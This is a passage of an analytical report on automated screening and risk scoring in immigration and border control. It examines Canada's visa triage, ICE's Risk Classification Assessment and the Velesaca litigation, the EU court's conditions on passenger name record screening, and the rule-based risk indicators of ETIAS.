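| Eligible applicants | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Approved automatically | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Eligible people left for officers | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Wrongly refused by officers | 300 | 700 |
| Share of eligible people wrongly refused | 3.3% | 7.8% |

An eligible applicant from B is now more than twice as likely to be wrongly refused as one from A, although the software has refused nobody and the officers treat both groups alike. The department could fairly reply that B's applicants are better off too, since their rate of wrongful refusal used to be 10%. They may also wait less, because officers have 40% fewer eligibility checks to do. The department would still have to justify the gap between the two groups, though these improvements would help it do so.

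The reply also depends on officers keeping the same standards. In the example, 10% of all applications are ineligible, but the share is about 17% among those that still reach officers for an eligibility check. Officers know that the easy cases have gone, so even an unlabelled file comes with a mild warning. If they become stricter and wrongly refuse 13% of the eligible people they see, 910 eligible applicants from B are wrongly refused, compared with 900 before automation.

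A feedback loop like the British one can arise in Canadian visa triage even if the designers never count a refusal against anyone. If officers were too harsh on one nationality ten years ago, fewer of its citizens now have the earlier approval that gets an application classed as routine.

The department could measure much of this. For each nationality, it could calculate what share of the people found eligible were approved by the software rather than by an officer, and then compare those shares. It could also send officers a random sample of routine applications without telling them, to learn how often they would refuse people whom the software approves.

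### What the Canadian assessments cover

Canada's main safeguard is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect for federal departments in 2019. Before using an automated decision system, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results. It must update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change, and tell people in advance that it uses automation.

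The assessment is a questionnaire in which answers earn points, and the total puts the system at one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards the department must apply. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), an answer to a member of parliament, lists seven published assessments. The one for overseas visitor visas was published on 21 January 2022, three days before the department announced the worldwide extension, and put the system at level 2. The Directive has allowed systems at that level to make decisions without direct human involvement, so the department's ban on automatic refusals is a policy choice that goes further than level 2 requires.

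IRCC has used the same one-way design elsewhere. Its assessment for work permits, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), refers in its title to "Positive Eligibility Determinations".

An impact level describes how much a system could affect people and what precautions its owners say they take. It does not measure bias, and a level 2 system could approve one nationality at three times the rate of another with equally good applications. The department has also published an outside review of the visitor visa triage by the National Research Council. The council wrote it in 2018, the year of the Chinese pilot, so it could not test how the rules would treat applicants from the rest of the world four years later. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the page that hosts both documents, acknowledges that the review does not cover everything in the later Directive. Canada has released nothing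 on this system as detailed as the Dutch audit, which had its own faults.

Canadian courts have reviewed the officer's decision and paid little attention to the software behind it. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a work permit applicant objected to the department's use of Chinook, a separate program that helps officers process files. The Federal Court answered that an officer had made the decision and that its task was to judge whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of any contribution from artificial intelligence. That approach suits a complaint about one refusal, but it is much less useful to someone who objects that people of another nationality rarely reach an officer's eligibility check at all.

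The department still says the visitor visa model approves eligibility before an officer decides. The Directive has been under its fourth review, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* gave late spring 2025 as the planned publication date for the result.

### How the US score works

US immigration law lets Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) hold people while a court decides whether to deport them. The Supreme Court has accepted this civil detention as a way to stop people from absconding or endangering others. For most people without certain criminal records, ICE may choose between detention, release under supervision and release on bond, a deposit of at least $1,500 that the person loses if they fail to appear. Officers must make this choice separately for each person.

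A 2009 study for ICE recommended a formal risk assessment (Koulish 2018, *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era*). The agency adapted one from criminal justice and called it the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA). It began a pilot in July 2012 and was using the tool nationwide by the end of January 2013. The RCA is a set of point tables and rules, with no machine learning. The government kept the tables secret until a freedom of information lawsuit, after which Evans and Koulish published them in *Manipulating Risk* (2020).

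The danger score, which ICE calls risk to public safety, begins with the charge or conviction that brought the person to the agency's attention. A minor offence adds two points and a murder seven. Older convictions add fewer points. A minor one adds two for the first five years, one for the next five and none after that. Pending and dropped charges also count. Suspected gang membership originally added seven points, the same as a murder.

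Ties to the US reduce the flight score. In the first version, having a spouse or child with US citizenship subtracted two points, and living with close relatives and having a lawyer each subtracted one. Having no stable address added two points, and a final deportation order with no appeal pending added five. A low flight rating required a total of minus five or less, so a person needed several ties to be rated low.

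The tool turned each total into a low, medium or high rating and looked up the pair of ratings in a grid. The grid gave one of four results: release, detention with a bond, detention without a bond, or "supervisor to determine", which made no recommendation. A supervisor always made the final decision but had to justify in writing any departure from a recommendation.

The tool's treatment of drunk driving suggests that it measured more than danger. ICE classed the offence as minor, which would normally mean two points, but a special rule raised it to seven. A second formula, which set the security level for people already in detention, left out this rule, so the same conviction counted as serious when ICE decided whether to detain someone but as minor when it decided how closely to guard them.

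### Vulnerable people and mandatory detention

Two groups of fields could override the scores. Officers first had to record any "special vulnerability" from a list of 11, including serious illness, disability, pregnancy, sole care of a child, and being a victim of persecution or torture. ICE had told the UN refugee agency that it would not detain vulnerable people unless a statute required it to.

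The designers did not write that promise into the tool. If a vulnerable person scored low on both danger and flight risk, the RCA recommended release. In most other cases it left the choice to the supervisor, who could detain the person without overriding a recommendation. In one example, the training guide recommended releasing a man receiving hospital treatment for diabetes, but it added that this decision was not required and that each field office would influence the result.

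*Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) examined 454,891 detention decisions from 2012 to 2016. Officers had recorded a vulnerability in 6% of them. Of the 21,674 vulnerable people whom no statute required ICE to hold, the agency detained 57%, most of them without bond. Recording a vulnerability did make some difference, since ICE released 37% of all vulnerable people and about 6% of everyone else. Koulish and Evans think officers missed many cases, because 17% of the people in a detailed sample were women and 37% came from El Salvador, Guatemala or Honduras, where many people flee violence. This is plausible, especially since people had to disclose torture or sexual abuse to the agency detaining them, but the records cannot show how many cases officers missed.

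The other override worked in the opposite direction. Congress requires ICE to detain people it charges as deportable on certain grounds, mostly criminal ones. The RCA compared the charges on a person's deportation papers with a list of those grounds and, if any matched, recommended detention without bond regardless of the scores. ICE's training course gave the example of a drug possession conviction that the tool rated as low danger but that still led to detention.

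This override is a hard constraint that applied even to people with a vulnerability, and it worked much more consistently than the promise to vulnerable people. Of the 83,101 people it covered, ICE detained 97% without bond.

Koulish and Evans argue that mandatory detention holds people who are not much riskier than those ICE chooses to detain, but their figures are more mixed. Among detainees held under the mandatory rule for criminal grounds, 45% had a high danger rating, compared with 25% of those whom ICE could have released. But 48% of the mandatory group had a low flight rating, compared with 29% of the others. The danger score is based largely on criminal records, so a group selected for its convictions was bound to score higher on it. The figures also show that more than 23,000 people whom the tool rated high on neither scale had no chance to ask for bond on the ground that they posed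 little risk.

A fixed override repeats any error in its list. Evans and Koulish found that ICE's list included violating a protection order, such as an order to stay away from a former partner. Congress made that a ground for deportation but not for mandatory detention. The mistake may have affected thousands of people, who received paperwork stating that they could not ask a judge for bond. A lawyer could have found the error by comparing the list with the statute, but the list was secret. Neither detainees' lawyers nor immigration judges received the RCA's results.

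### How the recommendations changed

Koulish and Evans count 19 changes to the tool between 2012 and 2016. The table gives the three main versions' recommendations for people whom no mandatory rule covered. "Detain" means detention without bond.

| Danger | Flight | From July 2012 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
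| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | Detain |
| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Low | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Medium | Bond | Detain | Detain |
| High | High | Bond | Detain | Detain |

At first, none of the nine combinations led to a recommendation of detention without bond. By 2015, five did, and ICE had removed the bond recommendation. ICE also changed the cut-offs, so a danger score of four, which counted as low in 2013, counted as medium from January 2014.

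The 2014 changes were partly a response to disagreement among staff. In February 2013 supervisors were overriding a quarter of the tool's recommendations, most often because the tool recommended bond for people in expedited removal, a fast procedure without a court hearing. ICE soon made detention without bond automatic for them. Drunk driving was the next most common reason. Some field offices never offered bond to anyone with a drunk-driving record, and supervisors overrode about 30% of the recommendations in drunk-driving cases. Headquarters rewrote the scoring to "strengthen alignment" with the decisions officers were already making, rather than telling those offices to follow the tool, and predicted fewer overrides.

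ICE had designed the tool to estimate danger and flight risk but now judged it by how often officers agreed with it. An agency that measures success this way will copy its officers' habits into the tool, whether or not those habits reflect risk. The British visa tool had a similar feedback loop through past refusals, but ICE staff created theirs by editing the point tables by hand. Evans and Koulish asked for any evidence that had validated the risk factors or supported the changes, and the government produced none.

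In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo tested the pattern statistically. They compared how often officers disagreed with the tool about low-risk people and about high-risk people. The larger the gap between the two rates, the more punitive the next version of the scoring was.

Some of the changes favoured release. The 2014 version gave more weight to family and a settled home, and it recommended release for people rated low for danger and medium for flight risk. The 2015 version stopped counting ordinary traffic offences.

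It also rebuilt the flight score around the Obama administration's enforcement priorities. Anyone who had entered without permission after 1 January 2014 received 14 points, enough for a high rating in almost every case. The score no longer counted pending applications, work permits or having a lawyer in a person's favour, or a history of absconding against them.

To show the effect, the table applies all three versions to an example case. A man crossed the border in spring 2014, and ICE assesses him in late 2015. He has lived with his American wife for a year and has a work permit. Police have charged him with driving without a licence, and he has one earlier conviction for the same offence.

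| Version | Danger score | Flight score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 4 (low) | −5 (low) | Release |
| January 2014 | 4 (medium) | −10 (low) | Supervisor decides |
| February 2015 | 0 (low) | 11 (high) | Supervisor decides |

If he had crossed in December 2013, with the same home and family, the last version would have given him a flight score of −3 and recommended release.

The administration was entitled to decide whom to pursue first, but a priority for deportation is not evidence that a person will abscond. The Supreme Court has accepted civil detention because of flight and danger, so by labelling the new factor "flight risk", ICE made a policy preference look like the legal test. A recent arrival may well have fewer reasons to stay in one place, but the score already measured those reasons directly, through family and address.

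In June 2017, under the Trump administration, ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release, so even a person with the best possible ratings could no longer get a recommendation in their favour. The Intercept (2020) described the tool as "rigged to provide only one solution: detention", which is slightly too strong because the tool could still leave a case to the supervisor.

*Risk Assessment as Policy*, a study of the 2017 change, finds that managers were able to alter officers' behaviour through the tool, and that officers did not adjust their reliance on it according to how well it performed. Koulish and Calvo's apparently opposite finding, that officers' preferences shaped the tool, can also be right, since officers may have influenced the early versions and managers may have used the 2017 version to influence officers. If so, a supervisor's signature was weak protection in either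 period.

### Velesaca v. Decker

In February 2020, two detained men, Jose Velesaca and Abraham Uzategui, challenged the change in federal court in New York. They sued on behalf of everyone whom ICE's New York office could have released but held without bond, and alleged that the office had followed an unannounced "No-Release Policy" since mid-2017. The case is usually called *Velesaca v. Decker*, after Velesaca and the office's director.

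Their main evidence was ICE's own data. The judge, Hellerstein, in *Velesaca v. Wolf* (the same case under another defendant's name), set out an expert's figures for people whom the tool had rated low for both danger and flight:

| | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cases | 874 | 322 |
| Released under supervision | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| Bond set | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
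| Detained without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |

Before the change, 47% of low-risk people could get out of detention, compared with about 4% afterwards. The first column also shows that the original tool did little to limit detention. Every version before June 2017 recommended release for low-risk people unless a mandatory rule applied, yet the New York office detained more than half of them without bond.

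The government denied that the policy existed, and its lawyers did not argue that a blanket policy would be lawful. A deputy director of the New York office said in a sworn statement that officers reviewed each case individually. In the 2019 fiscal year, 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests involved people with criminal convictions or pending charges. He also said that more people nationwide were failing to appear in court after release. The government's lawyers added that the tool only assisted supervisors, who kept the decision "squarely" in their own hands.

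Hellerstein found the denial hard to reconcile with the figures. The government had not shown that criminal records or missed hearings rose sharply in 2017, and the record suggested that ICE was arresting more people without criminal backgrounds. The expert compared only people with low ratings, which answers much of the government's objection but not all of it, because ICE changed the meaning of "low" several times during those years. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers, though, the 2017 version classed significantly more people as risks, which should have left the safest people in the low-risk group and made them easier to release.

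The figures do not show whether the tool or an instruction to staff had the effect, since the plaintiffs said both changed at about the same time. The court did not need to settle this to hold that the plaintiffs were likely to prove the policy existed. It found that such a policy would break the rule that officers must consider each person individually, and that ICE had adopted it without explanation or public notice. It also found that loss of liberty was an irreparable harm and that the coronavirus pandemic made detention more dangerous.

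On 31 March 2020 Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction barring the New York office from applying any standard for release stricter than the one it had used before 6 June 2017. He published his full reasons on 4 May. The order did not cover people who had already had a bond hearing before an immigration judge, including Velesaca. He had two convictions for drunk driving, and the immigration judge had refused him bond, so an individual review might not have freed him. Hellerstein rejected a separate claim that ICE ignored disabilities, because the plaintiffs had no data to support it.

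The injunction covered the office's decisions but did not require ICE to repair the score. The plaintiffs' lawyers returned to court in December 2020. According to the New York Civil Liberties Union's filing (NYCLU, 2020), an ICE witness testified that the agency had not identified or changed any substantive detention policy in response to the order. ICE was still using the June 2017 version of the tool.

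An order like Hellerstein's would now be harder to get. Immigration law restricts injunctions that cover a whole class of people, but he had reasoned that a court could still order ICE to obey the law. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Garland v. Aleman Gonzalez* (2022).

Since then, changes to mandatory detention have mattered more than changes to the points. The Laken Riley Act of January 2025 extended mandatory detention to many people in the country unlawfully whom police have arrested for offences such as theft or shoplifting, even without a conviction. In July 2025 ICE told its staff to treat people who had entered the US without inspection as ineligible for bond, however long ago they had arrived. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which sets precedents for immigration judges, adopted the same reading that September in *Matter of Yajure Hurtado*. Many federal judges rejected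 it in the months that followed. Where that reading applies, neither flight risk nor danger affects whether a person is eligible for bond.

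## The EU court's conditions for screening air passengers

In 2022, in a case about airline passengers, the EU's Court of Justice set conditions for the scoring rules. Courts in Canada and the US mostly reviewed officials' decisions rather than the rules.

### From booking to arrival

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR). Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), airlines must send these records to a passenger information unit, an office that each member state sets up within its law enforcement services. This applies to every flight between the EU and other countries, and states may extend it to flights within the EU. A record can have up to 19 headings, including the itinerary, payment, baggage, seat and changes to the booking. If the airline has collected passport data, the record also includes nationality, gender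 and date of birth.

The records reach the unit one or two days before departure, according to a staff review by the European Commission (2020). Software compares them with databases of wanted people and with criteria that officials set in advance, which the Commission describes as combinations of fact-based signs of risk. A criterion might pick out passengers who take a longer, more expensive route than a tourist would choose and who booked through a travel agency that traffickers are known to use. After arresting several drug smugglers, one unit wrote criteria based on their bookings, and these criteria later led to the arrest of a passenger carrying four kilograms of heroin.

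If a record matches, an official at the unit reviews it by hand. If the official confirms the match, the unit passes the case to the police or another authority, which may question or arrest the passenger. States may use the records only against terrorism and serious crime. Serious crime means offences on a fixed list that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of this system, which also covered trains, buses and ships. Belgium's constitutional court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the Directive was compatible with the rights to privacy and data protection. In its *Judgment of the Court* (2022), in case C-817/19, the Court of Justice upheld the Directive, but only by reading it much more narrowly than its wording suggests. The conditions come from that reading, so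 a state could copy the Directive into its own law word for word and still apply it unlawfully.

### A day's passengers

The court noted that at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out, on review, to be incorrect matches. It took this from the Commission's review, which gives the share of passengers flagged by software and the share passed on to other authorities. For a day with 100,000 passengers, those shares work out as follows:

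| | 2018 rates | 2019 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by software | 250 | 590 |
| Passed on after review | 40 | 110 |
| Dropped after review | 210 | 480 |
| Share of flags dropped | 84% | 81% |

Five out of six is 83%, so the court's "at least" is slightly too high for 2019.

The Commission regarded these figures as evidence of a well-targeted system, since more than 99% of passengers are never flagged. The court called the number of false positives "fairly substantial". Both descriptions are accurate, because the court was considering the share of flags that were wrong rather than the share of passengers who were flagged.

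The figures are less useful for judging the criteria, because they also include database matches. Many database errors involve mistaken identity. If the airline has not supplied a date of birth, staff may be unable to tell a passenger from a wanted person with the same name. One state reported that it had to discard a large majority of its matches because such details were missing. Some of the 480 may therefore have been correct matches that nobody could confirm. The 110 were people a reviewer thought worth a closer look, and some of them were probably innocent. The Commission also warned that national statistics were not fully standardised.

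The court let the system stand despite these errors because the screening had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. But it held that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on officials properly checking the matches.

### The conditions as a specification

The table lists the main conditions with their paragraphs in the judgment. The last column shows whether a tester could check each condition, whether someone must first choose a number that the court did not give, or whether the condition concerns procedure.

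| Condition | Paragraphs | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Use the records only against terrorism and serious crime, and never for immigration control | 233–237, 288 | Test |
| Compare records only with databases of people or objects sought or under alert | 187–188 | Test |
| Fix the criteria in advance | 180, 194 | Test |
| Do not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review | 194–195 | Test |
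| Do not base criteria on protected traits | 196–199 | Test |
| Keep records beyond six months only where there is objective evidence of risk | 255–262 | Test |
| Do not put a protected group at a particular disadvantage through neutral criteria | 197 | Number |
| Aim the criteria at people who might reasonably be suspected | 198 | Number |
| Count exonerating as well as incriminating facts | 200 | Number |
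| Review the criteria regularly and keep false positives as low as possible | 201, 203 | Number |
| Have a person review every match | 203–208 | Procedure |
| Give people reasons they can contest | 210–211 | Procedure |
| Cover flights within the EU only after assessing the threat | 167–174 | Procedure |

The first group of conditions is easy to turn into tests. A tester can list the databases connected to the software and search for old records that nobody has marked as evidence. To check that the criteria are fixed, the tester can run the same records twice, a month apart. If a passenger gets a different result and no official has approved a change, the system fails the test.

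Police and other authorities, not the unit, decide who is in the databases. The court requires them to add people on objective and non-discriminatory grounds (paragraph 190), but a tester who has only the passenger software cannot verify that they do. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, doubted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) that any police database could meet this condition.

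The ban on protected traits covers race or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, and sexual life or orientation. It does not list sex, age or nationality, although the passport data include all three. A criterion targeting young men of one nationality would therefore pass a simple search for banned fields. It might still be unlawful, because the Directive separately forbids authorities to make discriminatory decisions about passengers, and its preamble mentions sex and age in that context. The court recommended basing criteria instead on how people behave when preparing for and taking a flight.

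National authorities told the Commission that their software blocks or deletes sensitive data. The Commission concluded that this made it impossible to design criteria based on protected traits. Blocking or deleting the data rules out criteria that name a trait, but a route to a place of pilgrimage can still be a proxy for religion. The court observed that passenger records, taken together, may reveal dietary habits or state of health.

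### Where the court left out the number

Like the EU directives on equality, the judgment forbids a "particular disadvantage" without specifying how large the disadvantage must be. It may also be stricter than ordinary equality law. Under the Directive on passenger data, criteria must "in no circumstances" be based on the listed traits. The Court of Justice held that this ban covers indirect discrimination and did not mention the usual exception for a neutral rule with adequate justification.

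Suppose a criterion flags 0.6% of all passengers but 1.2% of those from one ethnic group. On a literal reading of the court's conditions, the criterion would be unlawful however many traffickers it caught. Few criteria about routes would be lawful on that reading, since air routes are closely linked to ethnic origin. A later court could avoid this result by holding that a justified disadvantage isn't discrimination, but designers of passenger systems can't rely on that.

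The requirement of reasonable suspicion is also hard to apply. Screening under the Directive is supposed to find people whom nobody suspected before, yet the criteria must target people who might reasonably be suspected. The two aims are compatible if the travel pattern itself creates the suspicion. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, takes this view in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025). It says the facts behind a criterion must be capable of supporting reasonable suspicion before the unit starts screening, and that a police officer's purely subjective expectation is not enough. But neither the board nor the court says what share of matches must prove correct, so lawyers could disagree about whether a pattern is good enough if one in 50 people who fit it is a smuggler.

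A system can formally count an exonerating fact but give it too little weight to change the result. In an invented system, a passenger gets one point each for paying in cash, booking on the day of travel and taking an unusually long route, and two or more points lead to a flag. One woman has all three points, but her record also shows that the airline cancelled her direct flight that morning, which explains the late booking and the detour. If the designer subtracts two points for a cancelled flight, she ends up with one and is not flagged, but if the designer subtracts only half a point, she has two and a half and is flagged. To apply the condition on exonerating facts meaningfully, a tester would have to check whether such facts ever change the result.

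The court requires units to learn from experience and reduce false positives "as much as possible". How far they can do so depends mostly on the base rate. Suppose ten of the day's 100,000 passengers are involved in serious crime, and the criteria catch eight of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of everyone else. About 500 people would be wrongly flagged, so more than 98% of flags would be wrong. At least half of the flags would be right only if the system wrongly flagged no more than eight people, or about one innocent passenger in 12,500. A unit could therefore improve its criteria greatly and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

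A unit could also reduce false positives by flagging fewer people, but it would then miss more criminals. The court mentions false negatives but does not specify how many a unit must accept to avoid flagging innocent passengers. As with any threshold, someone has to choose the ratio of missed criminals to wrongly flagged passengers.

### Review and reasons

The unit must not pass on a match if human review finds no grounds for reasonable suspicion, or if there is reason to believe the result is discriminatory. States must give reviewers clear and objective criteria for judging both questions, and the unit must document its work. If the reviewer's conclusion conflicts with the software's result, the authority that receives the case must prefer the reviewer's conclusion.

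The first part is realistic if the unit has enough staff. At ten minutes each, the 590 flags in the 2019 example would take about 98 hours, a full working day for 13 people. Six people would have less than five minutes for each flag.

A reviewer usually cannot do the second part with a single file, because indirect discrimination appears in the pattern of flags across groups, and every file in a discriminatory pattern may look reasonable on its own. Reviewers would need statistics by ethnic origin or religion, which the unit is not supposed to have. The court also gives the unit's data protection officer and the national supervisory authority a role in checking for discrimination, and the officer must have access to the criteria and databases (paragraph 212). Both are better placed to study the whole pattern, but they would need similar statistics.

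The right to reasons has two stages. While an authority is handling the case, it may keep the exact criteria secret, but the passenger must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the software work to decide whether to go to court. If the passenger goes to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the software applied them. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk. The British ruling on the sham marriage criteria allowed more secrecy, but it came in a freedom of information case rather than a challenge by an affected couple.

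The court does not say how much detail the first explanation needs. A passenger would learn almost nothing from "Our system looks for unusual travel patterns", but listing the conditions and their weights would help smugglers avoid matching them. An authority could perhaps name the types of data that led to the match, such as payment and route, without disclosing the combination.

### Whether the judgment bans machine learning

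In paragraph 194 of its judgment, the court says that the word "pre-determined" rules out artificial intelligence in "self-learning systems ('machine learning')", capable of changing the assessment process, including the criteria or their weights, without human intervention or review. Lawyers disagree about whether this bans machine learning altogether or only systems that modify themselves. The answer may also affect the EU's travel authorisation system, which has its own screening rules.

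There are good arguments for reading the judgment as a complete ban on machine learning. The court uses "machine learning" as a synonym for self-learning systems. In paragraph 195, the court adds that because such technology is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program produced a match, which could make human review pointless and deprive people of an effective legal remedy. This concern also applies to a neural network that is no longer updated, since it is just as opaque as one that changes daily. In paragraph 180, the court also prevents states from relying on screening methods that the Directive does not expressly mention.

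However, most machine-learning models do not change on their own after training. If the court meant to ban all of them, its words about change without human intervention or review would be redundant. The Directive also lets units analyse old records to create and update criteria, so finding patterns in data is part of the system the court upheld. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* reads the passage as limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop criteria, which would make the restriction relevant before the screening software is switched on.

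A model that adjusts its weights after every flight is unlawful on either reading. The narrower reading allows a model that learns a short table of points from old cases if an official checks and approves each entry, and opacity is hardly a concern with such a table. A large neural network with frozen weights is harder to defend. It doesn't change without permission, but an official who approves a million weights has not meaningfully reviewed them, and the unit may be unable to explain a match to a judge.

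The narrower reading fits the wording better, but the court's reasoning still rules out many models that never update themselves. A cautious designer would use machine learning only to suggest criteria that officials can read, test and approve.

A system without machine learning can also break the rule. The Dutch visa model uses fixed rules to generate new profiles every month. If a passenger unit did the same and nobody reviewed the new profiles, its criteria would change without human control, which is the court's main concern in paragraph 194.

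### How states have applied the judgment

In 2020 the Commission found that some states had not implemented the original safeguards correctly. Four had not properly written the ban on discriminatory criteria into national law, and five had not transposed the duty to make non-discriminatory decisions.

The court left Belgium's constitutional court to decide whether the Belgian law could be upheld if read narrowly. The EU court indicated that the Directive probably did not allow Belgium to keep every passenger's data for five years or to let the intelligence services use the data for their general monitoring.

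Governments' first concern was flights within the EU. By 2020 all but one member state had told the Commission that they collected data on these flights. Under the judgment, a state may collect data on all of them only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable, and a court or independent body must be able to review the decision to do so. Otherwise the state must limit collection to particular routes, travel patterns or airports and justify its choice.

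The Czech presidency of the EU's Council, where national ministers meet, saw "strong operational reasons" to keep screening flights within the EU, according to Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights*. Several governments complained that selecting flights had significant disadvantages, and the presidency suggested looking for alternatives that might comply with the judgment. In November 2022, members of the European Parliament worried that states were trying to get around the ruling, but the Commission assured them that states wanted to comply, according to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*.

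By March 2025 some states had begun to adapt to the court's conditions, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) found a "substantial lack of implementation efforts" and called on states to change their practice and their laws. It recommended that states reassess their choice of flights at least every six months as a general rule, and it accepted that a small country with few airports might lawfully end up covering nearly all of them. The board did not propose a limit on false positives or say which kinds of machine learning are allowed. A new version of the board's statement in July 2026 changed only a footnote.

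The EU's new Regulation 2025/13 covers the collection of passport-type data for police use and sets criteria for selecting flights within the EU, which the EDPB considers consistent with the judgment. Airlines have generally not collected such data on these flights. The Commission argued in 2020 that dates of birth would prevent many false matches between people with the same name. Reducing false positives this way would require airlines to send the authorities more data about everyone on the selected flights.

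## The EU travel authorisation system and its screening rules

The Court of Justice set its conditions for passenger screening six years after the EU passed the law. For the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), the EU wrote comparable limits into the 2018 Regulation from the start. People who can visit Europe without a visa, such as Americans and Japanese, will have to apply online before they travel. Software will check each application against police and migration databases and compare it with a list of "specific risk indicators". A risk indicator is a combination of traits, such as nationality, age range and occupation, that marks an application for manual review. As the Regulation describes it, this comparison follows a set of rules and needs no machine learning.

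ETIAS is not yet in operation, so the wording of the law is still the best evidence of how it will treat travellers.

### From statistics to a manual check

Article 33, the first in the Regulation's chapter on *The ETIAS screening rules and the ETIAS watchlist*, divides the writing of the indicators between the European Commission and the ETIAS Central Unit, an office of Frontex, the EU's border agency. The Belgian Cour constitutionnelle's judgment *Arrêt n° 162/2025* (2025) describes what will happen once somebody applies. The table combines both sources.

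| Step | Who acts | What they may decide | Main check on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Member states, EU databases and health agencies | What to report to the Commission | States must back their reports with facts |
| General definition of the risks | Commission | What counts as a security, illegal immigration or high epidemic risk, within the Regulation's definitions | Parliament or the Council can block it |
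| Specific risks | Commission | Which risks the indicators must address | A committee of member states votes; review at least every six months |
| Indicators | Central Unit | Which traits to combine, and when to revise or delete a combination | It must consult the ETIAS Screening Board |
| Comparison | Software | Nothing | None needed if the rules are fixed |
| First manual check | Central Unit | Whether a hit is false | 12-hour limit |
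| Decision | National unit of one member state | Whether to authorise travel | Appeal under national law |

Frontex cannot add to the risks the Commission has specified. For example, if the Commission has specified overstaying by people who take illegal seasonal work, Frontex's Central Unit may look for them by nationality, age and job group, but it may not start looking for people likely to need hospital treatment. Within a specified risk, Frontex chooses the traits and can change them without a vote. The Screening Board, made up of the national units and Europol, the EU's police agency, has only an advisory role.

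An application without a hit will lead to an automatic authorisation, valid for three years or until the passport expires. If there is a hit, Central Unit staff first check whether it is false. This check is useful for database matches, where two people may share a name. It will do little about matches with an indicator, because there is rarely any doubt about whether an applicant is, for example, a 25-year-old builder from the listed city. Nearly all indicator matches should therefore reach a national unit, which normally has 96 hours from the application to decide and may ask for documents or consult other countries.

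Article 26 of the Regulation forbids the national unit from deciding automatically on the basis of a risk indicator and requires it to assess each applicant individually. ETIAS therefore resembles Canada's visa triage, in which software may approve people but never refuse them. In Belgium, Immigration Office staff will manually handle hits about illegal immigration. A section of the national crisis centre will manually handle security and epidemic hits after getting reasoned opinions from seconded specialists, such as police and intelligence officers. Refused applicants must be given reasons, and in Belgium they can ask the immigration court to annul the decision.

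### Refusals as evidence of risk

Article 33 lists six kinds of evidence from which the Commission defines the risks, and four of them are based on refusals. These four include "abnormal rates" of refusals at the border for a group of travellers and abnormal rates of refused travel authorisations. The authorisation rates come from ETIAS's own statistics, so the law provides for the kind of feedback loop that critics found in the British streaming tool.

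The feedback loop in ETIAS is tighter than the British one in one respect, because the system automatically grants any application that produces no hit, and nobody can refuse it. British officials also decided green applications and could refuse them. Suppose cities A and B each send 10,000 applicants with equally good records, and database hits lead to 50 refusals from each city. The Central Unit then adopts an indicator that matches 1,000 other applicants from A, and a national unit refuses 100 of them, bringing A's total to 150.

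City A now has a refusal rate of 1.5% and city B has one of 0.5%. If officials had examined 1,000 similar people from B just as closely, they would have refused about 100 of them as well. The software let them through, so A's recorded rate is three times B's. The Commission decides whether that is "abnormal", since Article 33 sets no figure. The British authorisation of 2011 did set one, though it was low.

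The evidence on overstaying should be better because it comes from the Entry/Exit System (EES), the EU's new register of short-stay visitors' border crossings, which is meant to cover people whether or not anyone has flagged them. The Commission could therefore check whether the people an indicator matched overstayed more often than everyone else. It still could not learn how refused applicants would have behaved. The EES also records refusals at the border, but these depend on whom the guards decide to question.

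Exit records are useful only if they are complete. Suppose 1% of visitors overstay, and the equipment at one airport fails to register 2% of departures. The recorded overstay rate for people who leave through that airport will be about 3%, and most of those recorded as overstayers will have left on time. Travellers of a nationality that mostly uses that airport would appear about three times as likely to overstay as they are. This is a practical risk, because technical failures in the EES caused the latest ETIAS delay.

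The Commission must review the specific risks at least every six months, which should stop a single bad month from counting for years. But if the Commission uses the refusal statistics again in each review, it will keep finding the same gap between A and B.

### What the bans cover

Under Article 33, an indicator must be "a combination of data including one or several of" these traits: age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education (primary, secondary, higher or none) and current job group. The word "including" could mean that an indicator may add any other answer from the application form as long as it uses one listed trait, in which case the list limits very little. A careful designer would therefore treat the list as complete.

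The article then requires indicators to be "targeted and proportionate" and adds two bans, which are worded differently.

| Trait | On the list of inputs? | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, age | Yes | An indicator may not be based "solely" on a person's sex or age |
| Nationality, country and city of residence | Yes | None by name |
| Education, occupation | Yes | None by name |
| Colour, race, ethnic or social origin, genetic features, language, opinions, religion or belief, trade union or national minority membership, property, birth, disability, sexual orientation | No | An indicator may never be based on "information revealing" them |
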